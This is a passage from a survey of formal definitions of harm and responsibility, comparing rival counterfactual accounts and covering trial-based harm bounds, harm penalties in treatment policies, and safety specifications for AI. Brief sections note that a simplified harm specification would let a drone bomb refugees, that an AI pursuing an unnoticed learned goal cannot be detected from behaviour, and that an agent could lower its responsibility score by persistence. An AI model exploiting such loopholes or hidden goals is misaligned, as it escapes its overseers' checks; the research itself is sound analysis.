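The manufacturer's model contains only the first two actions. With a default of 1, H1 holds. H2 holds because of the third row, where the car does not intervene yet hits nothing, just as Billy's accurate throw does not hit the bottle. But if the car had really done nothing, Bob would have been worse off, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

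Bob's model adds the warning. H3 also holds relative to that alternative, so the car strictly harmed him. The definition narrows the dispute to whether Bob could have avoided the crash in 8 seconds and whether the warning belongs in the model, but it does not show who is right. Including the warning should not depend only on what the car could do, because a manufacturer could then avoid findings of strict harm by building cars with fewer options.

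Other philosophers, including Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, deny that there is any harm in cases like the manufacturer's version. Their view is understandable, because the finding of harm depends on a situation that could not have occurred on that road.

H3 excuses an action only if the alternative was worse, not if it was equally bad. Suppose an agent must choose which of two children lives and which dies. Beckers and colleagues set the default at both children living. If the agent chooses the first child, one can hold fixed that this child lives and switch the choice to the second, so that both live. The choice therefore counts as strict harm, and so would the opposite choice. A machine with an absolute rule against strict harm would have no permissible option.

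### A default action or a default utility

The definition of counterfactual harm from the same year compares what an agent did with a default *action*. Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can never be harmful under this definition, even if a doctor follows the guidelines and the recommended drug causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is instead a level of utility, such as that of the patient's earlier condition, the prescription counts as harm.

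Richens and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. They claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, not that the default action is harmless, and they say one can always choose another default, such as no treatment. Beckers and colleagues answer that the notion has little purpose if any action can be the default, and that Richens and colleagues set out to define when an action causes harm but define only when it causes harm relative to a chosen default. The objection has some merit, but there is no rule for choosing a default utility either.

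Path-specific harm also requires the analyst to choose which causal routes to include. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst much more freedom to obtain the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians have always had to specify a baseline and, where relevant, a set of routes when measuring treatment effects.

In simple cases, the two definitions are closer than this argument suggests. Richens and colleagues show that with one action, one outcome and no uncertainty, they can reproduce the rival definition from their own. To do this, they calculate the harm relative to every possible default action, take the largest result, and count it only if the person ended up below the default utility. They think taking the largest result overestimates harm, and they offer several counterexamples.

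One of these extends the golf club story. Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare to if Robin were holding a golf club. Batman knows none of this and keeps his clubs, and Eve robs Robin.

| Case | With a default utility | With a default action |
|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps clubs that Robin had no reason to expect | No harm: Robin is at the default | No harm: keeping them is the default |
| Batman keeps clubs that he owed Robin | Harm: Robin is below the default | Harm: giving them is the default |
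| Batman keeps clubs that would have deterred Eve | Harm: the robbery puts Robin below the default | No harm: keeping them is still the default |

Richens and colleagues consider the third case another failure to benefit, since Batman had no duty to give away his clubs. Beckers and colleagues disagree, because causing someone not to have golf clubs is different from causing someone to be robbed. They also use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, so that a forest fire can harm people without being to blame. They see this as a further advantage of a default utility, because Richens and colleagues choose default actions by asking what the agent ought to do, and a fire has no obligations.

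This reply is consistent, but it implies that anyone else who could have given Robin a golf club also harmed him, just as the Queen's failure to water a stranger's flowers was a cause of the flowers' death. A court could accept that result and then ask who was to blame. But an engineer could not use the definition alone to make a machine avoid causing harm, because the machine would have to prevent every robbery it could.

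A second counterexample does not depend on the meaning of "harm" in the same way. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore a cause of the death and counts as harm. It is even strict harm, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had tried. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, and the total harm under the definition of Richens and colleagues is zero.

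Beckers and colleagues treat such cases as an unsolved problem about causation rather than harm. In their simpler version, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot. One soldier is a spy who does the opposite of what he is told, so one of them will shoot either way. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if he gives the order and much less so if he doesn't, although the two cases have the same structure. Beckers and colleagues note that one could appeal to norms, which treat giving an order to shoot differently from not giving one, but they set the problem aside. A definition of harm based on actual causation can use the definition of causation to handle preemption, but it also repeats that definition's mistakes.

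In a third case, Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve replaces it, so Bob ends up with what he had before. If that amount is the default, H1 fails, and the theft did not harm him under this definition. If the default were set high enough to count the full theft, Bob should expect to have more money the more Alice steals. Path-specific harm avoids this problem by excluding the causal path through Eve. Beckers and colleagues reply that the intuition that the theft harmed Bob is really about blame. The outcome could instead be Bob's balance before the refund, but then whether the theft counts as harm would depend on when the modeler measures the balance.

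Richens and colleagues also doubt that anyone could compute the rival definition in realistic settings. It requires searching every alternative action and every set of variables one might hold fixed, and even their own model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022, later expanded), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether harm occurred is as hard as deciding whether something is a cause under the 2015 definition. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small. One could round continuous doses to the nearest milligram, but a clinical model with many outcomes and a long series of decisions would be much harder to search.

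### Measuring how much harm

*Quantifying Harm* also turns the definition into a number. If *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* caused *O* = *o* rather than *O* = *o′*, the harm relative to that alternative is:

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

The harm of *X* = *x* is the largest such value over all alternatives, or 0 if *X* = *x* caused no such loss. Because of the minimum, utility above the default does not count toward the harm. Suppose Robin's utility is 0 when Eve robs him, 0.8 when she does not, and 1 when he also has the clubs. With a default of 0.8, the harm Batman causes in the robbery case is 0.8, and the missing clubs add nothing to it.

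The minimum also means that agents are not at fault for missing a default they could not reach. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. If Alice has only $5, a tip of $5 does no harm, although it gives the waiter a utility of 0.05 and the default is 0.2. A tip of $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 does no harm, even though tipping all $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

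Richens and colleagues treat benefit as the opposite of harm, while Beckers and colleagues allow a range of outcomes between the two that are neither. For example, if guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one within that range does neither.

The two approaches give different figures for the treatments with equal recovery rates. Half of untreated patients recover, treatment 1 does not work for 40% of patients, and treatment 2 kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues set the default at recovery and compare all the options at once. They count every death after treatment 2 as harm, because the drug caused it even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20% who die after treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 0.2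 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

| Choice | Patients who die | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, with recovery as the default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The 46% follows from the same reasoning, because 92% of the patients who would die untreated would recover with at least one of the treatments.

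Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so it should prefer doing nothing to treatment 2. That would follow if Richens and colleagues simply minimised harm, but they subtract harm from utility, and their agent gives treatment 2 unless its aversion to harm is very strong. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 never makes a patient worse off than no treatment. Doctors would say it is less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, but they wouldn't say it harms them. The 16% also depends on which drugs exist, since treatment 1 would harm no one if treatment 2 had not been invented.

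### Averaging over chances and people

Beckers and colleagues consider it natural to judge a risky policy by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results, but they argue that this sometimes leads to unreasonable conclusions. In their example, a manufacturer must decide how fast its driverless cars should travel. At the speed limit, one trip in a million ends in a fatal crash. At 80% of the limit, one in two million does. The passenger's utility is 1 for a quick, safe trip, 0.9 for a slower one and −1,000,000 for death.

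With a default of 1, the slow car causes a harm of 0.1 on almost every trip. The fast car causes a harm of about 1,000,000, but only on the one trip in two million where driving slowly would have saved the passenger, so its average harm is 0.5 per trip. Minimising average harm therefore means choosing the slow car, as does maximising utility. Yet most people drive at the limit and want a driverless car that does the same, even after hearing these numbers.

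Beckers and colleagues propose replacing each probability with a weight that reflects how people respond to it. Drivers treat the chance of a fatal crash as practically zero. If that chance is given a weight of 0, the fast car's expected harm falls to 0 and the fast car becomes the better choice. People may also give an unlikely event too much weight. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result.

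The same idea explains a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. He argued that most people consider one premature death worse than five million headaches, five million headaches worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that risk worse than one premature death. These judgments form a circle. But in the comparison with headaches, people run the risk by driving to buy headache tablets, while in the comparison with a premature death, a poisonous gas threatens a city. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people underweight the familiar danger and overweight the frightening one, so the two comparisons involve different risks.

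This is plausible as an account of how people think, but it is less clear that a manufacturer should use such weights. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 500 more people, and the weighted sum would include none of those deaths. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider what people ought to prefer as well as what they do prefer. Because the formula weights the probability of each context separately, a modeler could also make almost any harm disappear from the sum by dividing one likely context into millions of unlikely ones.

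Total harm doesn't show how harm is distributed. A policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 has the same total whether they are selected at random or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues therefore list in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. If the average harm to any of these groups exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount β, they add a penalty α to the total. Here the population's average is 0.01. If all the victims belong to a listed group of 2,000, that group's average is 0.5, so the penalty applies for any β below 0.49. But the penalty is the same however many groups are singled out, so if every available policy singles out at least one, the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them.

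They also apply their approach to a familiar objection to adding up utilities. A hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues set the default at everyone's current state of health and conclude that taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving him alone harms no one. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the patients are alive now and will die without the organs. They will fall below their current state, and the hospital could have prevented it, so by H1 and H2, leaving the passer-by alone harms all five. To avoid this result, the patients' default has to be death.

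### Harm in safety specifications

Beckers and colleagues wrote with regulation in mind. They noted that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that the people the Commission consulted had wanted the term defined. A formal definition could also go directly into the requirements for an AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Halpern co-wrote, proposes that developers prove their systems safe the way engineers certify aircraft. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

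One natural specification is that the system never causes harm to a person. An appendix to the proposal restates H1 and H2 for this purpose, but it leaves out H3 and, to keep the explanation short, replaces Halpern's definition of a cause with the but-for test. The but-for test doesn't handle preemption, so if an engineer copied this simplified version, a drone could bomb the refugees without violating the specification.

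Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" but acknowledge that it would be very difficult to implement in a complex world model. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, the model would have to predict what people do with the advice and how it affects them. Easier measures that correlate with harm are risky because a capable system may satisfy them while still hurting people. For the near term, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend narrower specifications that do not mention harm, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

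Several later papers on AI safety use simpler notions of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues as its example of a causal account. Its own measure, however, compares a decision with a baseline decision that turned out well, without using a default utility or holding any variables fixed. Li and colleagues also compare two actions without a default utility.

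*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) lets the designer specify which event counts as harmful instead of defining harm in general. Its safeguard estimates how much releasing a prediction would raise the probability of that event, compared with withholding it. This assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. If withholding is also dangerous, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a system that acts in the world needs a conservative default action.

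## 2022–2026: Estimating harm from data, and the case against counterfactual harm

Both definitions of harm published in 2022 compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Someone with a complete causal model can calculate that second outcome. A hospital usually has no such model, only its patients' results, and because each patient either received the treatment or did not, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

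### What a trial can show

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average. It therefore shows what share of patients would recover with the treatment and what share would recover without it, but not what share would recover in both cases.

Suppose 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. Every patient belongs in one of the four inner cells of this table.

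| | Recovers if untreated | Dies if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | *r* | *b* | 80% |
| Dies if treated | *h* | *d* | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The treatment harms the patients in cell *h* and benefits those in cell *b*, but the trial gives only the totals. Cell *h* is part of the 20% who die if treated, so it cannot be larger than that, and it could be 0 if everyone who dies on the treatment would have died anyway. Subtracting the first column's total from the first row's gives *b* − *h* = 30%, so the treatment benefits between 30% and 50% of patients.

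In general, if *p*₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and *p*₁ the rate with it, then:

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

The lower bound on the share of patients harmed is above zero only if the treatment reduces the recovery rate. If 80% of patients would recover without the treatment and 50% with it, the treatment harms at least 30% of them.

A larger trial would measure the totals more precisely but would not narrow the range for *h*. The rates in the table come from Richens and colleagues' example of a drug that causes allergic reactions. They put the drug's expected harm at 10%, which is in the middle of this range.

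Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 90% recover untreated and 70% recover with treatment. Among the others, 10% recover untreated and 90% recover with treatment. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment must now harm 20% to 30% of carriers and at most 10% of the others, which is 10% to 20% of all patients. Doctors also learn not to give it to carriers.

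The range also narrows if we assume that patients who would recover untreated are at least as likely as the others to recover with treatment. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) gives the upper bound under this assumption as *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₁), or 10% in the table. The assumption is plausible because healthier people tend to do better with or without treatment, but no trial can test it.

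### The dispute over expected outcomes

Statisticians disagree about whether such estimates should influence treatment decisions. Much of the debate concerns an example that Mueller and Pearl published in 2023, which Scauda and colleagues summarise. In the example, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It kills no woman who would otherwise have lived, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl could give exact figures only because they combined trial data with non-experimental data, which Scauda and colleagues note is rarely possible.

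Other researchers have built counterfactual harm into rules for choosing treatments. Kallus derived the tightest possible bounds on the share of people a treatment harms. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied rules that give more weight to harming a patient than to benefiting one. Under such a rule, doctors treat a group if *b* − *w* × *h* is at least 0, where *w* is the weight on harm. They would treat the women in the example at any weight. For men, the result is 0.49 − 0.21*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 2.3. A hospital with a weight of 3 would leave men untreated, although the treatment would lower their death rate by 28 percentage points.

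Dawid and Senn, and Sarvet and Stensrud, hold that decisions should rest on expected outcomes alone. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, take the same side and state the rival definition, interventionist harm. A new treatment *a*₂ is harmful compared with the existing treatment *a*₁ if:

E[*U*(*Y*<sub>*a*₂</sub>)] < E[*U*(*Y*<sub>*a*₁</sub>)]

This inequality means that patients do worse on average with the new treatment. A trial can measure both sides without anyone knowing how the two outcomes pair up in each patient. By this definition, Mueller and Pearl's treatment harms neither women nor men.

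When there are only two outcomes and *w* is 1, the two approaches always give the same recommendation, because *b* − *h* equals the difference between the recovery rates. They can differ when *w* is above 1, meaning a death the treatment would cause counts for more than one it would prevent.

A man who is choosing for himself and cannot tell whether the treatment would save him or kill him has good reason to take the extra 28 points. The argument for a higher weight has to come from the doctor's duty not to harm patients, and a doctor who accepts that argument will usually have only a range for *h*. Scauda and colleagues say that women should come first if there is not enough treatment for everyone, but they do not try to settle whether men should get it.

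### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection concerns cases with more than two treatments and more than two outcomes. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, can have six outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). The numbers also serve as utilities.

| Treatment | Outcomes | Expected utility |
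|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, all of whom do better than they would have untreated. The other half end up with outcome 2, which is an improvement only for those who would have died untreated, and they could make up anywhere from none to 1/6 of all patients. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest.

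A second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half the patients would have had outcome 2 on strong antibiotics, and they do better on weak ones. The patients whom strong antibiotics would have cured do better only if weak antibiotics cure them without side effects, which is true of at most 1/6 of all patients. Weak antibiotics therefore also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.

Between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A patient does better untreated if they would have latent tuberculosis (4) without treatment and resistant tuberculosis (3) with weak antibiotics. The first is true of 5/6 of patients, and so is the second, so both are true of at least 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 2/3 of patients and at most 5/6.

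Suppose a hospital adopts any new treatment that benefits at least as many patients as it harms. It would replace no treatment with strong antibiotics, strong antibiotics with weak ones, and then weak antibiotics with no treatment. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive, and standard theories of rational choice rule them out.

Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on dice with the same property. The first die has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the second has three 2s and three 5s, and the third has five 3s and a 6. On average, the second beats the first in 7 of 12 throws, the third beats the second equally often, and the first beats the third in 25 of 36. Unlike throws of dice, a patient's outcomes under different treatments may depend on each other, but the circle persists under most assumptions about how they are related. It breaks only in extreme cases. For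 instance, if strong antibiotics would cure every patient who would have died untreated, strong antibiotics and no treatment are tied.

Expected utility cannot rank the treatments in a circle because it gives each one a single number, but that number depends heavily on how one values the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics score 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the treatments is reversed and no treatment comes first with about 6.7, even though both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. Sawant and Stensrud show that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments, so someone still has to decide how bad resistant tuberculosis is compared with death.

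### Which definitions the circle affects

The circle depends on counting every harm equally, so that saving a patient from death with strong antibiotics counts the same as sparing a patient nausea with weak ones. It also depends on changing the baseline by comparing each new treatment with the one before it.

If the baseline is always no treatment, the circle disappears even when one only counts the number of patients harmed. Strong antibiotics then harm fewer patients (between 1/3 and 1/2) than weak antibiotics (between 2/3 and 5/6).

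Weighting each harm by its size also removes the circle, even if the baseline changes, because expected benefit minus expected harm then equals the difference in expected utility, which cannot produce one. This remains true with harm aversion. An agent that subtracts λ times the harm from its utility will switch treatments only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the expected harm, so a series of switches that each harm someone can never lead back to the start. In the tuberculosis example, where every treatment has an expected utility of 3.5, such an agent would keep whichever treatment it started with. Its choice would then depend on history, which is a different weakness.

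The example therefore counts against a rule that compares treatments in pairs by the number of patients harmed, but not against the measure of Richens and colleagues, which weighs harm by size and uses a chosen default. If the default is no treatment and utilities range from 1 to 6, the expected harm is between 2/3 and 1 for strong antibiotics and between 2/3 and 5/6 for weak ones. Each treatment has one true expected harm, but the trial data only narrow it to a range. The default utility that Beckers and colleagues use also gives each treatment a single value if that default is held fixed.

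Sawant and Stensrud nevertheless list Richens and colleagues among the users of the definition they criticise. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is inadequate for decisions whenever there are more than two outcomes, but their example does not support so broad a conclusion. Their objection about evidence applies more widely, because the two ranges overlap and the trials cannot show which antibiotic does more harm when harm is measured by size.

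### Advice that leaves out the right answer

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a method for limiting harm despite this uncertainty. It applies to software that helps an expert classify something, such as a skin condition, by requiring the expert to choose from a short list of possible answers. The list can help by removing tempting wrong answers, but it does harm if it leaves out the right answer when the expert would have chosen it without the list.

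"Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets" compares the decisions experts made on their own with those they would have made using the software, whereas Richens and colleagues start from what happened under the action taken. This lets a hospital estimate the harm before it exposes any patient to the software.

The estimate needs an assumption about how experts respond to shorter lists. The stronger of two assumptions is that an expert who would pick the right answer from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. The harm rate is then the share of cases where the expert answered correctly without a list and the list leaves out the right answer. Nobody can check this assumption, because the same expert can't face the same case for the first time with two different lists.

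The weaker assumption is that experts are right at least as *often* with the shorter list, which an experiment can check. A list that contains the right answer might now mislead some experts, but it would have to correct at least as many others. The number misled therefore cannot exceed the number who were wrong alone and whose list contains the right answer. Suppose that in 3% of all cases the expert was right alone and the list leaves out the right answer, and that in 20% the expert was wrong alone and the list contains it. The harm rate is 3% under the stronger assumption and anywhere from 3% to 23% under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in practice too.

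To use the method, one chooses a maximum harm rate and tests lists of different lengths on a sample of cases where experts worked alone. The program then finds the settings that keep average harm below that maximum.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on 32,431 guesses by 145 people about what noisy photographs showed, with 16 possible answers. They used five image classifiers to make the lists and repeated each test with 50 random divisions of the data. Under the stronger assumption, the settings the program selected usually kept harm within limits of 1% and 5%. Every setting that shortened the lists did some harm, and the most accurate setting exceeded the 1% limit. A second dataset, with 194,407 guesses by 2,751 people who had used such lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

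The limit applies to the average over all cases. The method also treats every wrong answer as equally bad, so mistaking a melanoma for a mole would count the same as confusing two harmless rashes.

### A harm penalty for a series of treatments

Li and colleagues, whose penalty depends on how often an action leaves patients worse off than a reference action, fill the gap in the data with an assumed correlation. They suppose that a patient's outcomes under two treatments follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The harm rate of action *a*, compared with a reference action *a′*, is then:

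Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / σ), where σ² = *s*² + *s*′² − 2ρ*ss*′

Here *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes under the two actions, *s* and *s*′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new treatment improves the average outcome by 1 point and both standard deviations are 1. If ρ is 0, the treatment harms 24% of patients. If ρ is 0.5, it harms 16%, and as ρ approaches 1, the harm rate approaches 0. The data would look the same in every case, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values for ρ.

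Their program first subtracts the estimated harm rate, multiplied by a penalty β, from each recorded outcome. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy that maximizes the total of these adjusted outcomes over time. In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, the resulting policy did less harm than any of the alternatives they tested, but it also lowered the average outcome in the simpler of two settings.

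They also applied the method to HIV treatment, using five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic patients, though they call this a real-world application. The results below are for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment decisions | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Best outcome, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Harm penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

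A penalty of 3 cut the harm rate by more than half and lowered the outcome score by 12%. A penalty of 7 cut harm by three-quarters and lowered the score by 16%. The reductions in harm were similar when Li and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 or 1. But they report the same harm rates for the comparison policies at all three values of ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. Their results therefore do not show how much the harm estimates would change under a different assumption.

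The main version of the penalty ignores how severe each harm is. This cannot produce circular preferences, because the reference action stays fixed, but it could still favour a policy that causes a few disasters over one that causes many small setbacks. Li and colleagues also give a version that penalises the size of the harm.

### Changing a policy that is already in use

Scauda and colleagues plan for the worst case, so they don't have to guess the correlation. They start from the treatments people already receive and look for changes that raise the average outcome as much as possible while keeping the highest possible harm below a set limit.

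With two outcomes, the highest possible harm is min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁), the upper bound from the trial table, where *p*₀ now refers to the current treatment instead of no treatment. The best plan provably ranks groups of people by their average gain from switching divided by this worst-case harm, then switches the highest-ranked groups first until it reaches the limit on harm.

One of their examples has two types of patient and three treatments, numbered 0 to 2, with the same number of patients in each of the six combinations. Treatment 1 is best for type A and treatment 2 is best for type B, so patients in the other four combinations could switch to a better treatment.

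| Group | Success rate now | Success rate after switching | Gain | Worst-case harm | Gain divided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A on treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Type A on treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Type B on treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Type B on treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30% | 5% | 6 |

Suppose the limit on harm is 2% of the population. A planner who looked only at average gain would start with type A. The first row is a sixth of the population, and switching everyone in it could harm 15% of them, or 2.5% of the population, so only four-fifths of that group could switch. The overall success rate would rise by 6.7 percentage points. If the planner started with type B instead, both type B groups could switch, along with about 13% of the first row, and the success rate would rise by 12.8 points.

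Scauda and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the best plan moves people directly to the best treatment for their type, never to an intermediate one. The main condition is that the best treatment is at least as likely as any other to reach each level of outcome. This always holds when there are only two outcomes. The tuberculosis treatments don't meet the condition, because strong antibiotics prevent every death but leave half of patients worse off than if they had latent tuberculosis.

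Scauda and colleagues tried the ranking on results from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial, using 987 patients in four subtypes and ten treatment arms. Ranking by average gain gave top priority to moving patients with triple-negative cancer off the control treatment. The worst-case ranking put three groups in its top tier, all on the control treatment. There were too few data to rely on either ranking. In simulations with groups as small as the real ones, the method found only about half of the three or six groups that truly had the highest priority. They warn against using the results as clinical advice, partly because the trial changed patients' chances of receiving each treatment as it progressed.

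A planner who uses the worst case will not underestimate harm if the success rates are right, but may reject a change that would harm nobody. The limit also covers only the population as a whole, so one subgroup could bear most of the harm.

### What behavior reveals about an AI's beliefs

The same gap in the evidence arises when we ask whether an AI system believes its actions are harmful. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an AI chooses actions using an internal causal model. Observers cannot see this model, only what the AI does and what follows. The paper also assumes that the AI picks the action it expects to produce the best outcome, and that its beliefs about the effects of each action match what happens in its training environment.

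Outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0). The harm the AI believes an action *d* does, relative to a default *d*₀, is the probability in its internal model that the outcome would be good under *d*₀ and bad under *d*. Bellot and colleagues proved that the AI's behavior limits this probability to a range, and that the range can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

The formula printed in the June 2025 version does not match their definition, because it gives a harm of 1 when both actions always succeed. Their definition gives the same bounds as in a trial, max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁), where *p*₀ is now the success rate of the default and *p*₁ that of the AI's action.

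Suppose a medical AI prescribes a drug with a recovery rate of 80%, and 50% of patients would recover untreated. The AI may believe that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it, or that it kills 20% of all patients this way. It would prescribe the drug in either case, so an auditor cannot tell which it believes by watching it prescribe. If the drug's recovery rate were 40% and 90% of patients would recover untreated, the AI would have to believe that the drug harms between 50% and 60% of patients. Behavior can therefore show that an AI believes it is doing harm if its action has a lower success rate than the default. Bellot and colleagues state in their introduction that observers provably cannot infer an AI's view of harm from its behavior alone, but their theorem is weaker than that.

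Their result for fairness is bleaker. They ask whether the AI believes a person's outcome would have been different if the person had belonged to another group, such as another race or gender. The range of possible answers always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so no behavior could show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

These results also assume that the AI's idea of a good outcome matches the one observers record. Bellot and colleagues show in a related problem that if an AI has learned to pursue something else, and observers know nothing about how that goal relates to the outcome they record, they cannot use its past behavior to narrow down what it might prefer in a new setting.

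Behavior reveals so little about harm here partly because the AI chooses based only on outcomes. The choices of an agent with a penalty for harm would reveal more. If two drugs had the same recovery rate and the agent consistently chose one, an observer who knew about the penalty could infer that the agent believed the other did more harm.

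## 2018–2026: Dividing responsibility among people and AI systems

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a story to show how definitions of cause can go wrong when agents react to one another. A bodyguard who suspects that someone will poison a guest at dinner puts his only dose of antidote in the guest's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the guest dies. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

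The bodyguard's choice fails the but-for test, because the guest would have died either way. But Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold the poison in the wine fixed. Moving the antidote to the wine would then save the guest, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. This verdict relies on a hypothetical case in which the assassin sees the antidote go into the wine and poisons the wine anyway.

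Groups raise a different problem because they can bring about an outcome that no member could have prevented alone.

### Causes among agents who react to one another

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a group's decisions as a series of time steps. At each step, every agent sees part of the situation, updates what it knows and chooses an action. The actions and chance determine the next situation. To turn this into a structural causal model, they give each random event its own exogenous variable, so a context fixes the whole history. In this model, each action depends on the agent's information state, which is everything the agent uses to decide.

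Under their definition, a set of actions *A* is an actual cause of an outcome, under a contingency *W* made up of other actions, if three conditions hold:

- *A* and *W* together form a but-for cause. Changing *A* and setting *W* to suitable values prevents the outcome, and no smaller set of actions would do.
- Every agent acting in *A* would have had the same information in the changed history.
- Every agent acting in *W* would have had different information.

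In the poisoning example, the guest would have survived if the assassin had poisoned the water instead. The assassin's act is therefore a but-for cause by itself, so no minimal set can include both it and the bodyguard's choice, and only the assassin caused the death.

The conditions about information matter in another of their examples, in which an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if he did not use the first. He poisons the water at the first chance. To save the victim, one must change that act and also stop him from poisoning the water later, so the but-for cause includes his *not* poisoning it at the second chance. Because he would have known at the second chance that the water was still safe, the new definition treats this omission as a contingency and the first poisoning alone as the cause.

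Like Halpern's definitions, this one counts an antidote as a cause of survival even when someone added poison only because the antidote was there. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that one could add a normality ordering to it.

They also found a flaw in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Applied to whole agents, this score divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. An assassin who would have tried again if the first attempt failed scores 1/2, while one who would have given up scores 1. An AI agent could likewise lower its score by being more persistent. To prevent this, they leave an agent's own later actions out of the contingency when scoring that agent, so both assassins score 1. They also replace the single highest score with a weighted average over all the causes, although someone has to choose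 the weights.

They compared the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In games with 12 actions, most histories had at least 13 actual causes under Halpern's definition, and at least four of these broke the new rule about minimal sets. Correcting for both new rules changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. The choice of definition therefore often matters, though these results don't show which definition is right.

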